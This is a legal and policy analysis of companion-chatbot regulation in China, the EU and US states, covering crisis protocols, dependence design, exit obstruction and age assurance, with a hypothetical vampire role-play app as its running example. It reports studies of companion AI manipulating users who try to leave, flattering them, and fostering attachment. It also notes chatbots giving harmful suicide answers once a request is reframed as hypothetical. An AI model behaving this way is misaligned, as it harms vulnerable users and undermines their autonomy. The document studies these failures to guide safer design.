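| Murder told by the killer | Minor | Inferred: keep from minors if graphic | Settled: national youth law applies; the result varies | Settled for games: states can't ban the violence; inferred for chatbots |
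| Character who despairs of life | Adult | Inferred: unlawful if death looks attractive, risky otherwise | Inferred: allowed unless it manipulates the user towards self-harm | Inferred: protected as fiction, but California's protocol may reach it |
| Character who despairs of life | Minor | Inferred: keep from minors | Inferred: as for adults, with age as a further ground for a ban | Inferred: as for adults, with added risk in Connecticut |
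| Villain who insults the user | Adult | Inferred: allowed within the story, unlawful if it harms the real user | Inferred: allowed unless it becomes harmful manipulation | Settled for human speakers: mostly protected, except real threats |
| Villain who insults the user | Minor | Inferred: block harsh abuse | Inferred: as for adults, with age as a further ground for a ban | Inferred: mostly protected, but rules on emotional manipulation may apply |

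The murder is the easiest scene to keep lawful, because the risk depends on details the story doesn't need. The vampire can describe the miller's fear and the blood on the snow. If the user asks which poison would leave no trace, he can name a fictional one. Naming a real poison and its dose would make the passage useful outside the story and weaken Hollowmere's legal position in all three jurisdictions. In China, the company should also avoid stories in which murder brings only rewards, since they come closer to spreading violence.

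The widow's scene is shorter and contains no blood, yet it carries more legal risk. If the user can talk her out of drowning herself, or if she dies and the town mourns her, an American or European provider could defend the scene fairly easily as fiction. In China, the first ending is safer because it discourages suicide, while the second might still hint at it. If she instead describes drowning as peaceful and asks the user to come with her, the scene clearly falls within the wording of China's ban. In the EU, that version could contribute to a breach of Article 5 if the user were dependent on her.

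American courts have drawn this line in cases about people. In 2014, Minnesota's supreme court struck down a ban on encouraging or advising suicide but kept the ban on assisting it. In 2019, the highest court in Massachusetts upheld the manslaughter conviction of Michelle Carter, who had pressed her boyfriend by phone and text message to go through with his suicide. Both cases concerned speech about a real person's death. The widow's despair concerns only her own fictional death until she turns to the user. Hollowmere's filter should therefore treat an invitation to the user differently from a character's own grief. In either case, it should check for signs that the user is at risk.

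The main distinction with insults is whether they target the user or the user's character. If the vampire calls the user's character, a traveller, a coward who left his sister to the wolves, he is insulting someone who doesn't exist. But Hollowmere's memory can unintentionally turn the insults on the user. If a user once mentioned his divorce, the software might retrieve that fact and the model might write, "No wonder she left you." China's ban on verbal abuse that harms users' dignity or mental health could cover that line, and it makes no exception for users who asked for a cruel villain. The simplest fix is for the app to keep facts about the user's real life out of the prompt whenever a hostile character is speaking.

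In the United States, an insult of this kind is generally lawful, and a threat inside an obvious story is not a true threat. It could become one if the vampire named the user's real street and said he would be there tonight. Most state companion laws also require reasonable measures against emotional manipulation of minors. An isolated insult probably isn't manipulation, but having a villain tell a 14-year-old every evening that nobody else could stand her, and that she shouldn't bother talking to her parents, probably is.

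## Responding to users in crisis and limiting dependence

China and all twelve US state companion laws require providers to look for signs of suicide or self-harm and respond to them. The EU has no equivalent duty for companion apps, although a chatbot that pushed a dependent user towards self-harm could breach the AI Act's ban on harmful manipulation. China also restricts designs that foster emotional dependence in adults as well as children.

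### China: calm the user, then contact someone

Article 13 of the Anthropomorphic AI Measures requires two levels of response. In City-Yuwa's translation, a provider that notices extreme mood swings must promptly generate content that calms the user and encourages them to seek help. If the user is clearly in a situation that threatens their life or health, such as a suicide attempt or self-harm, the provider must intervene and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. The same applies to a major financial loss, so the duty could cover a user who tells a character that he is sending his savings to a fraudster.

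Article 12 makes this contact possible by requiring providers to have users register and give their age and the details of a guardian or emergency contact. Hollowmere's Chinese subsidiary therefore has to ask users for those contact details as well as a birth date.

The December 2025 draft also required a human to take over the conversation when a user clearly expressed suicidal intent, according to William Fry's *China's Draft Framework for Emotionally Interactive AI*, a law firm's summary. The final Article 13 doesn't mention a takeover, so software can probably handle the first response. Geopolitechs expected the draft's duties towards vulnerable users to be extremely difficult to put into practice. Dropping the takeover makes Article 13 cheaper to comply with, but providers still have to decide whether a user means what they write.

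### What the American protocols require

According to Tobey and colleagues, the state laws usually bar operators from offering a chatbot without a crisis protocol. California's SB 243 requires the operator to publish details of its protocol but doesn't specify what should happen if a user ignores the crisis referral and keeps talking about dying.

Oregon, Colorado and Georgia do address this. The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) requires "additional intervention" for a user who continues to express suicidal thoughts after a referral. The operator must use clinical best practices and expertise to decide how to intervene. The Georgia General Assembly's *Senate Bill 540* requires escalation procedures for "repeated or severe crisis indicators" but leaves operators to decide what those are.

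Colorado's law uses the same phrase, and the state has proposed a definition. In the Colorado Department of Law's August draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), indicators count if they recur throughout a user's interactions with the service or if an evidence-based method shows a heightened risk. Someone who confides in the vampire on Monday and the village priest on Thursday would probably meet the first condition, so Hollowmere should count warning signs by account, not by character. The final wording may differ because the draft was open for comment until at least 26 October, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*.

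| | California | Oregon | Colorado | Georgia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | 1 July 2027 |
| Risks covered | Suicide and self-harm | Suicide and self-harm | Suicide and self-harm | Also self-harm linked to eating disorders, and serious injury from threats of violence |
| First response | Referral to a crisis service | Link and contact details for the 988 lifeline, or a youth peer line for under-25s | Referral to a crisis service | Referral to 988 or a similar service |
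| If the signs continue | No specific rule | Additional intervention based on clinical practice | Escalation | Escalation |
| Yearly figures | To the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, from July 2027 | On a public website | To the attorney general, from July 2027 | On the operator's website and in the app |

The laws also differ on what a character may say. California's rule could cover the widow's despair, but Oregon's covers only content that encourages suicide or self-harm in the user, so a sad scene is much easier to defend there. Georgia requires reasonable measures against content that encourages, instructs in or "normalizes" severe harm. A story in which the whole town treats the widow's death as sensible might normalize such harm.

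None of the California, Oregon or Georgia texts requires the company to contact a relative.

### A protocol in use

Suppose a man who has talked every night for months to a chatbot playing a vampire writes, "I don't think I want to be here in the morning." His character is staying at an inn that the vampire plans to attack, so he may mean that the character wants to leave town. But the man also mentioned last week that he had lost his job.

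Hollowmere's input filter should check the message before it reaches the model playing the vampire, because a model playing a killer may answer with a threat. To assess the risk, the filter needs the recent conversation and any stored facts about the man's real life, although the app should keep those facts from a hostile character.

Several states require crisis-response methods to be evidence-based. Tobey and colleagues single out Hawaii and Oregon for references to clinical practice, but California's statute also requires evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation. The Colorado Department of Law gives examples, including the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale, which asks about suicidal thoughts, intent and behaviour, and the ninth question of the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire. Researchers validated these tools on people who answered direct questions. A filter that infers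 the answers from fictional role-play would need its own validation, even if its developers based it on the Columbia scale.

The safest response to an unclear message is for the app to pause the story and ask the man, out of character, whether he is thinking about killing himself. A 2014 review of 13 studies, by Dazzi and colleagues, found no significant increase in suicidal thoughts among people whom researchers had asked about suicide, though some providers may still worry that the question will plant the idea. Hollowmere should show a crisis line beside the question, since the man may close the app without answering.

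The crisis line number has to work where the user lives: 988 in the United States, 12356 in China, and 116 123 in many but not all EU countries. It should stay on the screen if the user returns to the story. A kindly doctor character shouldn't take over as the user's therapist. Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026) summarises a ban on presenting a chatbot's output as equivalent to the services of certain licensed professionals. Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026) tries to separate such claims from role play based on what a reasonable user would believe.

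If the man confirms that he is suicidal or keeps sending similar messages, the protocol should require a stronger response. Hollowmere could keep the story paused, ask follow-up questions written by clinicians and alert a trained employee. Ending the conversation abruptly might protect the company from giving a bad reply, but it could leave him alone when he most needs help. In China, the employee would also have to contact the person he named at sign-up.

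The last step is to record what happened. California and Oregon require a count of referrals, but this is a poor measure of quality, because false alarms inflate it and a filter that misses everyone produces a count of zero. Colorado's attorney general can ask for further metrics on whether safeguards are effective and reliable, which could include error rates. But Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* warns that operators may have to analyse chats and retain mental health information to comply, which could conflict with their privacy duties. In the EU, this information would normally be health data under the General Data Protection Regulation, so Hollowmere needs a specific legal ground for processing it, such as explicit consent.

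### Whose despair is it?

Fiction causes both false alarms and missed crises. A user who feels well can write a convincing suicide note for a character. Another user can have a character say what he can't bring himself to say directly, or claim that he needs information for a story because the model would otherwise refuse. Annika Schoene and Cansu Canca of Northeastern University showed in 2025 that several leading chatbots would give harmful answers about suicide once the user reframed the request as hypothetical or academic.

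Companion chatbots have responded poorly even when users state a problem openly. In a 2025 study in JAMA Network Open, Brewster and colleagues tested 25 chatbots by posing as teenagers in three kinds of emergency, including suicidal thoughts. General assistants responded appropriately in 83% of conversations and companion chatbots in 42%. Their referral rates were 73% and 11%. The study covered only 75 short conversations, two of the three emergencies weren't about suicide, and companies may have changed the products since. The error rate may well be higher in role play, because a user who speaks through a character is a harder case than one who states a problem openly.

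Campaigners in Colorado cited a nationally representative study which found that over 40% of young Americans who sought mental health advice from generative AI were never directed to professional help or crisis resources (Healthier Colorado, 2026). This figure is hard to interpret because many of these young people may have wanted advice about problems such as exam stress, for which a crisis line would have been inappropriate.

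Models themselves have improved. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 91% of more than 1,000 test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. The company chose these conversations because they were hard, so 9% isn't the failure rate in ordinary use. The test also didn't focus on long role play.

Even an accurate detector would raise mostly false alarms, because few users are suicidal at any one time. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. If the same share applied to the 150,000 monthly users of Hollowmere's Chinese version, about 225 of them would be at risk. If the filter caught 90% of those people and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else, it would flag about 200 people correctly and about 1,500 by mistake, so nearly nine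 in ten alerts would be wrong.

That is acceptable if an alert only pauses the story and shows a phone number, but it would be disastrous if each alert led to a call to the user's mother. Hollowmere needs a low threshold for asking the user a question and a much higher one for contacting anyone else.

### The objection to contacting relatives

The case for China's rule is that a relative can go to a suicidal person who may not call a hotline. The main objection is that users will stop telling an app the truth if they know it may report them. Many confide in a character because it can't tell their family.

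Some evidence for this comes from medicine. In a 1997 trial by Ford and colleagues, 562 Californian teenagers listened to a recording of a doctor's visit and said how they would behave with that doctor. An assurance of confidentiality raised the share willing to disclose sensitive information from 39% to 47%. Hypothetical visits are a weak guide to what Chinese adults will tell a chatbot, and nobody appears to have tested the effect of emergency contacts on companion apps. Still, the trial suggests that weaker confidentiality makes some people less willing to disclose sensitive information, though perhaps not most.

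A relative can also be the cause of the danger. A woman might be suicidal because her husband beats her, and he may be the contact she gave. Other users have told a character that they are gay but haven't told anyone at home. Article 13 requires providers to protect privacy while identifying risks, but it makes no exception for a contact who could harm the user.

The Chinese scholars Dong and Wang think the Measures do too little for adults with mental illness or intellectual disabilities because the rules classify users mainly by age. They propose that these users name a guardian or contact at registration, whose consent the app would need before offering emotional companionship. Users would also take a risk assessment before opening features such as highly immersive role play, and could appeal the result.

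The proposal presents the contact as a source of warnings and help, not a restriction on access. That is hard to reconcile with requiring the contact's consent, since a contact who refuses would keep the user out. The proposal also treats mental health as sensitive information and would bar companies from using the assessments for commercial profiling. A user who expects to fail an assessment could still lie, and the company would then know less about that user than before.

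*Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, 2026), an interview with Xin, treats the balance between autonomy and protection as unresolved. Hollowmere can reduce the harm while following the existing rule. It should explain at sign-up when it will contact someone, encourage users to choose a person they trust, and make that choice easy to change. An employee should review the conversation before making contact. The message should only ask the contact to check on the user, without revealing what he told the vampire.

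### China's limits on designing for dependence

A user can be dependent on a character without being in crisis. Article 8 of the Measures forbids providers from excessively pleasing users in a way that induces emotional dependence or addiction and damages their real relationships. It separately bans psychological manipulation that leads users into unreasonable decisions and harms their rights. Article 10 forbids providers from making it a goal of the service to replace social contact, control users' minds or induce dependence.

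The two articles need different evidence. Under Article 8, a regulator would look at how the character behaved and what happened to the user. A man who talks to the vampire every night but still sees his friends may be attached to it without the company having breached the article. Under Article 10, internal documents matter more. Few companies write down that they want to replace their users' friends, but a regulator could infer that intention if engineers trained the model to maximise hours of use, or if managers kept a feature after learning that it made users withdraw from other people.

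Article 10 also requires the provider to be able to warn users of excessive dependence and guide them on emotional boundaries. A vampire character in a role-play could still be warm, for example by asking about the sister a user has mentioned and encouraging him to visit her. A character who calls the sister jealous and unworthy of the user would come closer to what Article 8 prohibits.

American state laws rarely restrict designs that encourage dependence in adults. Oregon and Georgia limit replies that make users feel guilty for wanting to leave, but only when the user is a minor.

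### Leaving the conversation

Article 19 requires providers to give Chinese users an easy way to exit. When a user asks to leave through the window controls, a voice command or a keyword, the provider must stop promptly and must not obstruct the exit by continuing the interaction.

There is good evidence that companion apps have done what this article forbids. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues examined 1,200 goodbyes on the most-downloaded companion apps. In 37% of cases, the character answered with a manipulative tactic, such as making the user feel guilty, hinting that they would miss something or acting as though the user couldn't leave. One wellbeing app, Flourish, did none of this, so using a language model doesn't inevitably lead to this behaviour.

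The team then tested the tactics in experiments with 3,300 American adults. Manipulative replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed mainly out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment, and the tactics made them more likely to want to quit the app. The experiments measured a few extra messages in a single session, so they show that the tactics delay people from leaving, but not that the tactics cause lasting dependence.

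Role play also complicates Article 19. When the user's traveller says goodbye at the castle gate, the vampire can refuse to let him go as part of the plot. But if the user writes that he has to sleep because he has work tomorrow, the same refusal obstructs a real person. Hollowmere should provide an exit button that characters cannot respond to, and end the scene whenever the user gives a real-life reason for leaving.

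### Attachment and loneliness

It is less clear whether companions make people lonelier. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), by Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI, reports the best-known trial. They randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks by text or with one of two voices, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. People who used it more each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and spent less time with others.

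The trial is weak evidence for a limit on hours, however. The researchers didn't assign how much participants used the chatbot, so lonely people may have chosen to chat more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, and ChatGPT isn't a companion app.

In a larger study, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk and colleagues ran trials with 3,532 people, adjusting a model's internal activity to make it seek a relationship more or less strongly. In the four-week trial, users enjoyed the relationship-seeking versions less over time, yet grew more attached and more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. A month of use brought no measurable benefit to their psychological or social health. This supports Article 10 better than the MIT trial does, because the researchers varied the feature the law addresses.

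Experiments published in Science in 2026, which Dong and Wang cite, are relevant to Article 8's ban on excessive pleasing. Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In tests with about 2,400 participants, a flattering AI made people more certain that they were right in a personal dispute and less willing to repair the relationship. Participants also trusted the flattering AI more and were more willing to use it again, so a company that follows user ratings will tend to make the flattery worse.

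Other studies found benefits. De Freitas and colleagues reported in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* that a session with a companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos. Maples and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, and 3% of them (about 30 people) said it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. The survey had no comparison group and relied on users' own accounts, but that is still too many people to ignore when judging a rule that might drive users away.

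The short-term and long-term results can both be true, because a conversation with a role-play character may make an evening easier without making the user less lonely by the end of the month. In a two-week trial by Li, Dunn and colleagues with about 300 new university students, texting a randomly chosen fellow student every day reduced loneliness, while texting a supportive chatbot did no better than writing a brief journal. For someone with nobody else to text, the short-term relief may still be worth having, but none of these trials followed such people long enough to show what happens to them.

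## Establishing a user's age

A 15-year-old who tells Hollowmere she was born in 1999 gets the same vampire character as an adult. Under most American state laws, the company can rely on that birth date until it has reason to doubt it. China expects providers to identify minors who claim to be adults. EU law doesn't prescribe a single method, but the European Commission and Italy's data protection authority want providers to do more than ask for a birth date.

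### What triggers the duty

In City-Yuwa's translation, Article 14 of the Anthropomorphic AI Measures requires providers to take effective measures to identify minors while protecting users' privacy. A provider that identifies a minor must normally switch the account to a minor mode, and must give the user a way to appeal. The article doesn't specify a method or an acceptable error rate. Article 12 already requires users to state their age when they register, so "effective measures" presumably means more than asking. Chinese providers also need to know which minors are under 14, because those children need a parent's consent. Software that estimates age can't reliably tell a 13-year-old from a 14-year-old, which is much harder than telling a child from a 30-year-old.

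The state laws that Tobey and colleagues compared usually apply their protections for minors when the provider knows, or has reason to know, that a user is a minor. California's protections apply only to users the provider knows are minors, while some of Georgia's also apply to chatbots that a company directs or markets to minors, regardless of what it knows about a particular user.

A knowledge test can give a company a reason not to look for signs of a user's age. If Hollowmere never analyses its chats, it may never "know" that a user is 15, although a "reason to know" standard limits this tactic somewhat.

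From 1 January 2027, Colorado requires operators to use commercially reasonable or generally accepted methods to estimate the age of account holders and other users, according to the Colorado General Assembly. An age range is enough, according to a July fiscal note from the Colorado General Assembly (2026). Most of the protections still depend on the operator knowing that a user is a minor, and it is unclear how certain an estimate must be to count as knowledge. For example, Hollowmere's software might estimate a 60% chance that a user is under 18, which may not be enough for the company to "know" that the user is a minor.

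Georgia requires an age check only for features that may generate sexually explicit content, but adults must pass it too. The check must be proportionate to the risk, and the Georgia General Assembly's text allows age estimation, assurance based on the user's account and, where necessary, identity checks. Hollowmere's horror stories need no check under this provision if the app reliably blocks sexual scenes. If the filter often fails, Georgia could argue that every chat "may generate" sexually explicit content. The GUARD Act would require age checks far more widely if Congress passed it.

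### Whether the EU's guidelines on minors reach a chatbot

The European Commission's *Guidelines on measures to ensure a high level of privacy* (2025) are the most detailed EU text on age checks. They interpret Article 28 of the Digital Services Act, which covers only online platforms, meaning services that store information at a user's request and disseminate it to the public.

Hollowmere's public catalogue fits that definition much better than its private chats do. A companion app with one built-in character and no way for users to publish content is probably not an online platform. The guidelines mention AI companions as a risk when companies integrate them into online platforms, but this does not make every companion an online platform.

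Where the guidelines do apply, a company can't avoid them just by banning minors in its terms. If it has no effective way of keeping minors out, the European Commission treats the service as accessible to them. The Commission considers age verification appropriate for pornography, gambling and services whose own terms require users to be at least 18 because of risks to minors. Age estimation can be used instead temporarily, while good verification tools are unavailable.

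The guidelines recommend restricting the risky parts of a service rather than all of it. They also recommend that platforms publish their reasons for using or not using age checks, along with false positive and false negative rates. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission has said it will follow them in its own enforcement.

Under Article 28, platforms also don't have to process additional personal data to determine whether a user is a minor. This is hard to reconcile with a recommendation to verify ages. The Commission's solution is a credential that proves only that a user is old enough.

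For private chats, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) matters more than rules that cover only platforms, because it applies to stored conversations even if the app is not a platform. Italy used it against Replika.

### How each method works

Self-declaration is the simplest method. The user types a birth date or ticks a box, and the app checks whether she is old enough. If she is refused, she can type another date. A cooling-off period, which blocks a second attempt for a day or so, only helps if the app can recognise her when she returns. The Commission doesn't regard methods that minors can easily get around as effective.

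A document check takes longer. The user photographs a passport or driving licence, and software reads the birth date and looks for signs of forgery. The user then takes a selfie, which the software compares with the photo on the document. It often asks the user to move their head to show that they are really there. The result is accurate if the document is genuine and belongs to the user. But some adults have no suitable document, and others won't send one to an app they use for romantic role-play.

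Face estimation needs no document. A model trained on photographs of people of known age estimates a person's age from a selfie, without needing to identify them. In 2024, in the first report of its current evaluation, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found that the best algorithm's estimates for a large set of visa photos were off by 3.1 years on average. With errors of that size, a 16-year-old can easily pass for 19. Errors were almost always larger for women than for men.

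Companies therefore often require users to look well over 18. Yoti, a British age-checking company, reported in 2025 that its software correctly placed 99.3% of 13- to 17-year-olds under 25. At that rate, a check that passes only people who appear to be 25 or older would stop nearly all teenagers in that age group, but many people in their early twenties would need another way to prove their age. Images can also fool face checks. In July 2025, British users got past one on the chat app Discord with a realistic character from a video game.

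A company can infer a user's age from behaviour without asking the user for anything at first. A model learns patterns from accounts whose owners' ages the company knows, then gives every other account a score. OpenAI began rolling out such a system in ChatGPT in January 2026. It uses the account's age, the times of day when someone is active, usage patterns and the stated age, and defaults to the under-18 experience when the result is uncertain. An adult wrongly treated as under 18 can verify their age with a selfie or a document through Persona, an identity-checking company. In March 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's system had at one point classified about 12% of minors as adults.

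Character.AI uses a similar sequence. When it announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for minors, it said it would combine its own age model with outside tools, including Persona. Only users whom the model flags have to prove their age, so most adults never see a check.

A user's age is harder to infer in role play than in a general assistant, because users often write in character. An adult writing a boarding-school mystery may sound 15, and a 15-year-old playing a three-hundred-year-old vampire may sound much older. Hollowmere's model should therefore give more weight to what users say outside the story.

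Device and app-store signals rely on the age entered by whoever sets up the phone. A parent enters a child's age once, the operating system stores it, and each app receives an age bracket such as 13 to 15. California's Digital Age Assurance Act, due to start on 1 January 2027, requires operating systems and app stores to offer such a signal. An app developer that receives it counts as knowing the user's age range, so for many users the signal would supply the knowledge that SB 243 requires. The signal will be wrong if someone enters the wrong age or a child borrows an adult's tablet.

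The last method is a credential that shows only that the user is over 18. The user proves her age to an issuer, for instance with a national electronic ID, and the issuer places digitally signed tokens on her phone. When an app requires proof of age, the phone presents a token and the app checks the signature, without learning her name or birth date. The Commission recommends that the issuer be independent of the platform. It also recommends zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique for showing that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it.

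The EU is building an app on this principle. A&L Goodbody's *Protection of minors on online platforms* (2025) describes the prototype released with the 2025 guidelines as the intended "gold standard" for age assurance. The Commission called the app technically ready in April 2026, but within days the security consultant Paul Moore showed that someone holding the phone could reset the app's PIN and use the credential stored there. Such a flaw can be fixed, but it is harder to stop an older sibling from lending a child an unlocked phone. EU Digital Identity Wallets, which member states are due to offer by the end of 2026, can also prove a user's age without revealing other personal data.

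China has a partly comparable tool in its national network identity service, which is voluntary for users and can confirm someone's identity to a platform without sharing their identity document. Chinese rules on facial recognition also bar companies from making a face scan the only way to verify identity if another method would work.

### A hypothetical million users

Suppose an app has 1,000,000 users, of whom 10% are minors. Its age classifier correctly identifies 95% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults as minors. It would miss 5,000 minors and flag 140,000 users, made up of 95,000 minors and 45,000 adults. About a third of the flagged users would therefore be adults.

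The company can change the score at which the software flags someone. The first and last rows below use assumed but plausible error rates for a more lenient and a stricter setting, respectively.

| Hypothetical setting | Minors caught | Minors missed | Adults wrongly flagged | Adults among those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 80,000 | 20,000 | 9,000 | 10% |
| Middle | 95,000 | 5,000 | 45,000 | 32% |
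| Strict | 99,000 | 1,000 | 135,000 | 58% |

Moving from the lenient to the middle setting wrongly flags about 2.4 more adults for each extra minor caught, and moving from the middle to the strict setting wrongly flags more than 22. The strict setting may be reasonable if a flag only hides the goriest characters until the user takes a selfie, but it probably isn't if a flag closes an account that someone has used every night for a year.

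As with suicide alerts, false alarms make up a larger share of all flags when the group being sought is rarer. If only 1% of the million users were minors, 84% of the people flagged at the middle setting would be adults.

If all 95,000 flagged minors appealed through a selfie check that wrongly passed 5% of them, another 4,750 would get through, almost doubling the number missed. China requires a route of appeal, and wrongly flagged adults need one, but the check used on appeal has to be more accurate than the classifier.

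### Replika and the Italian regulator

The fullest European record of a companion app's age checks is an Italian decision, *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025). In it, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, recounts its case against Luka, the American company behind Replika.

On 2 February 2023, the Garante ordered Luka to stop processing the data of people in Italy, which in effect shut Replika there. Replika's sign-up page asked for a name, an email address and a gender, but not an age. The chatbot kept talking to users who said they were minors, and its replies could be sexually explicit. Luka promptly blocked Italian users. It told the Garante that Replika was for adults only and that its mobile app already had an age gate before the order. But the Garante found that Replika had no age verification in place on 2 February.

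In June 2023, the Garante suspended the block on six conditions. Luka had to put an age gate on every registration page and add a cooling-off period, so that a rejected child couldn't immediately enter a different birth date. It also had to submit a plan for keeping under-18s out, possibly with software that analysed users' language. The other conditions covered the privacy policy, users' data rights and a way to report inappropriate replies. In July, Luka reported that it had met all six.

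The Garante continued its case over Luka's practices as they stood in February 2023. Luka did not respond to the formal allegations in 2024. On 10 April 2025, the Garante found that the company had failed to identify a legal basis for each use of personal data, had given users inadequate information and had no age checks. On 19 May, the Garante announced a €5 million fine and a new investigation into how Luka trained its model.

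The Garante's reasoning on age relies on data minimisation, the GDPR rule that a company may process only the data it needs. Luka said that Replika was for adults, so it did not need children's data, but it collected that data because it had no age check. The Garante also found that Luka had breached the duty to build data protection into a product's design. It held that Luka could not wait for Europe to agree on a common standard for age verification.

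The Garante also tested the age gate that Luka had since added and found three flaws. Users could change their birth date after signing up, so a child could then enter her real age and keep her access. Users could avoid the 24-hour cooling-off period by opening a private browser window and giving another email address. The software asked users to confirm their age only when they stated unambiguously that they were under 18, not when there were other clear signs. The Garante gave Luka 30 days to fix these problems but did not require passports or face scans.

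Hollowmere could fix the same flaws cheaply by locking the birth date and acting when a chat contradicts it. But the minimisation argument doesn't fully apply to Hollowmere, because it admits minors. It would instead have to comply with the GDPR's rules on children's consent. The Garante found no breach of those rules in Luka's case because Luka didn't offer Replika to children.

Luka has challenged the decision in court, and the published version omits the passages on the fine while the case is pending. No judgment appears to have been published by December 2026.

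A ruling about ChatGPT suggests one way a company might challenge a regulator's decision on age checks. In November 2024, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined OpenAI €15 million, partly for lacking such checks. The Tribunale di Roma (2026) held the decision unlawful because the Garante was no longer the competent authority. Under the GDPR, a company with a main establishment in the EU deals chiefly with the regulator in that country, and Ireland's regulator had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its main establishment in February 2024. The court held that the Garante should then have transferred its pending case to Ireland, even though the alleged breaches predated that recognition.

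Luka made a similar claim in 2023, saying it had an establishment in the Netherlands. But the Garante found no evidence of one, and Luka hadn't supplied the name or address of a Dutch company. The OpenAI ruling is unlikely to help Luka unless it has better proof for the court. That ruling also doesn't settle what a good age check looks like, because the court decided the case on which regulator was in charge.

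### *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*

American companies have a constitutional argument against compulsory age checks, but the Supreme Court weakened it in June 2025. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the Court voted six to three to uphold a Texas law that makes commercial websites verify visitors' ages if more than a third of their content is sexual material harmful to minors.

Justice Clarence Thomas's majority opinion starts from the rule that minors have no right to see material that is obscene from a minor's perspective. A state may keep it from them, and asking for proof of age is an ordinary way to do so, as with alcohol. Adults have a right to see the material, but in Thomas's view the law burdens that right only incidentally. The Court therefore applied intermediate scrutiny, under which a law must serve an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than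 necessary.

Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the three dissenters, would have applied strict scrutiny, as the Court had done in earlier cases about sexual material online. Texas would then have had to show that no less restrictive measure could achieve its aim equally well. She didn't say the law would necessarily fail.

The reasoning extends fairly easily to a chatbot mode built for explicit sexual role play. Georgia's age check resembles the Texas one, but it applies to any feature that may generate sexual material, whereas the Texas law covers only sites with a large share of it. Georgia's law also refers to sexually explicit conduct without excluding works that have serious value for minors, so it could cover some material that older teenagers have a right to read.

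*Paxton* is much harder to extend to a vampire character's ordinary horror, because minors have a right to violent fiction under *Brown*, the video game case. A state that required proof of age for all AI conversation would also be checking adults who wanted help with a recipe. In December 2025, a federal judge in Texas made a similar distinction when he blocked a state law requiring app stores to verify every user's age. He compared it to making bookshops check every customer at the door. Texas appealed the ruling.

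Colorado's law is somewhere in between. It covers conversation that is mostly lawful for minors, but an operator could comply by analysing data it already holds, so most adults wouldn't have to do anything to prove their age. Colorado could also argue that it regulates how companies design a product, not what the product may discuss. The Supreme Court didn't decide in *Paxton* whether that is enough.

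### Privacy and speech objections

One privacy objection to age checks is that the data they collect can leak. In October 2025, Discord reported that hackers who breached an outside contractor might have obtained images of government IDs from about 70,000 users, many of whom had submitted them to appeal a decision about their age. On a companion app, a stolen ID could also link a named person to months of sexual or suicidal conversation.

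Georgia's law addresses this partly by barring operators from selling data collected for age assurance or using it for anything else, and by generally requiring them to delete it within 24 hours unless another law allows longer. These limits help, but a breach can happen within a day. An "over 18" token is a better solution because the app never receives the document.

Inferring age spares most people a document check, but it may mean searching intimate chats for signs of youth. Even if a provider already scans those chats for suicide risk, that doesn't justify every further use of them. Hollowmere could start with less revealing signals, such as account history, before it analyses the chats themselves.

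Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report for a technology policy think tank, opposes age checks for all users. She proposes that operating systems offer parents an optional "child flag", which apps with age-restricted content would have to respect. No chatbot would need to collect more data, and adults would notice no change. However, the flag would protect only children whose parents switch it on. It would work well as a first layer, but a provider that sees plain evidence of a child behind an unflagged account should still act on it.

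The speech objection is partly about anonymity. Some adults will give up a lawful conversation, particularly one about sex, if they have to identify themselves first. A website can keep a record of the check, whereas a shop assistant who glances at a driving licence usually doesn't. *Paxton* makes this argument difficult to win for sexual material, but it remains strong for everything else. A cautious provider may also keep minors from fiction that they have a right to read.

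Vague definitions can make providers more cautious still, because a company unsure whether a law covers it might check everyone's age to be safe. *Veto Request Letter on GA SB 540* (2026), from the technology trade group CCIA, objected that Georgia's phrase about simulating "a sustained human or human-like relationship" is open-ended and subjective. The objection is weaker than it sounds, because the statute covers a chatbot only if it also remembers the user, asks unprompted emotional questions and keeps up a personal dialogue. Hollowmere's characters remember the user and keep up a personal dialogue. But if the vampire never asks how the user is feeling unless the user brings it up, the company has a real argument that Georgia's age check doesn't apply to him.

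## What minors may be offered

Once Hollowmere knows that a user is 15, it has to decide what she can use. Lawmakers have tried three approaches. A prohibition bars minors from a whole type of companion. A restricted version gives them a reduced app with limits that parents can adjust. Safeguards let minors use the ordinary product but require the provider to stop it from behaving in particular ways, such as making a child feel guilty for leaving. China combines the first two approaches, and most American state laws rely on the third. The EU has no rule specifically about companions for minors.

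### China: no virtual partners, and a minor mode for the rest

Article 14 of the Anthropomorphic AI Measures, in City-Yuwa's translation, forbids providers from offering anyone under 18 a virtual relative, partner or other intimate relationship. Parents can't waive the ban. For other human-like services, a provider needs a guardian's consent only if the user is under 14.

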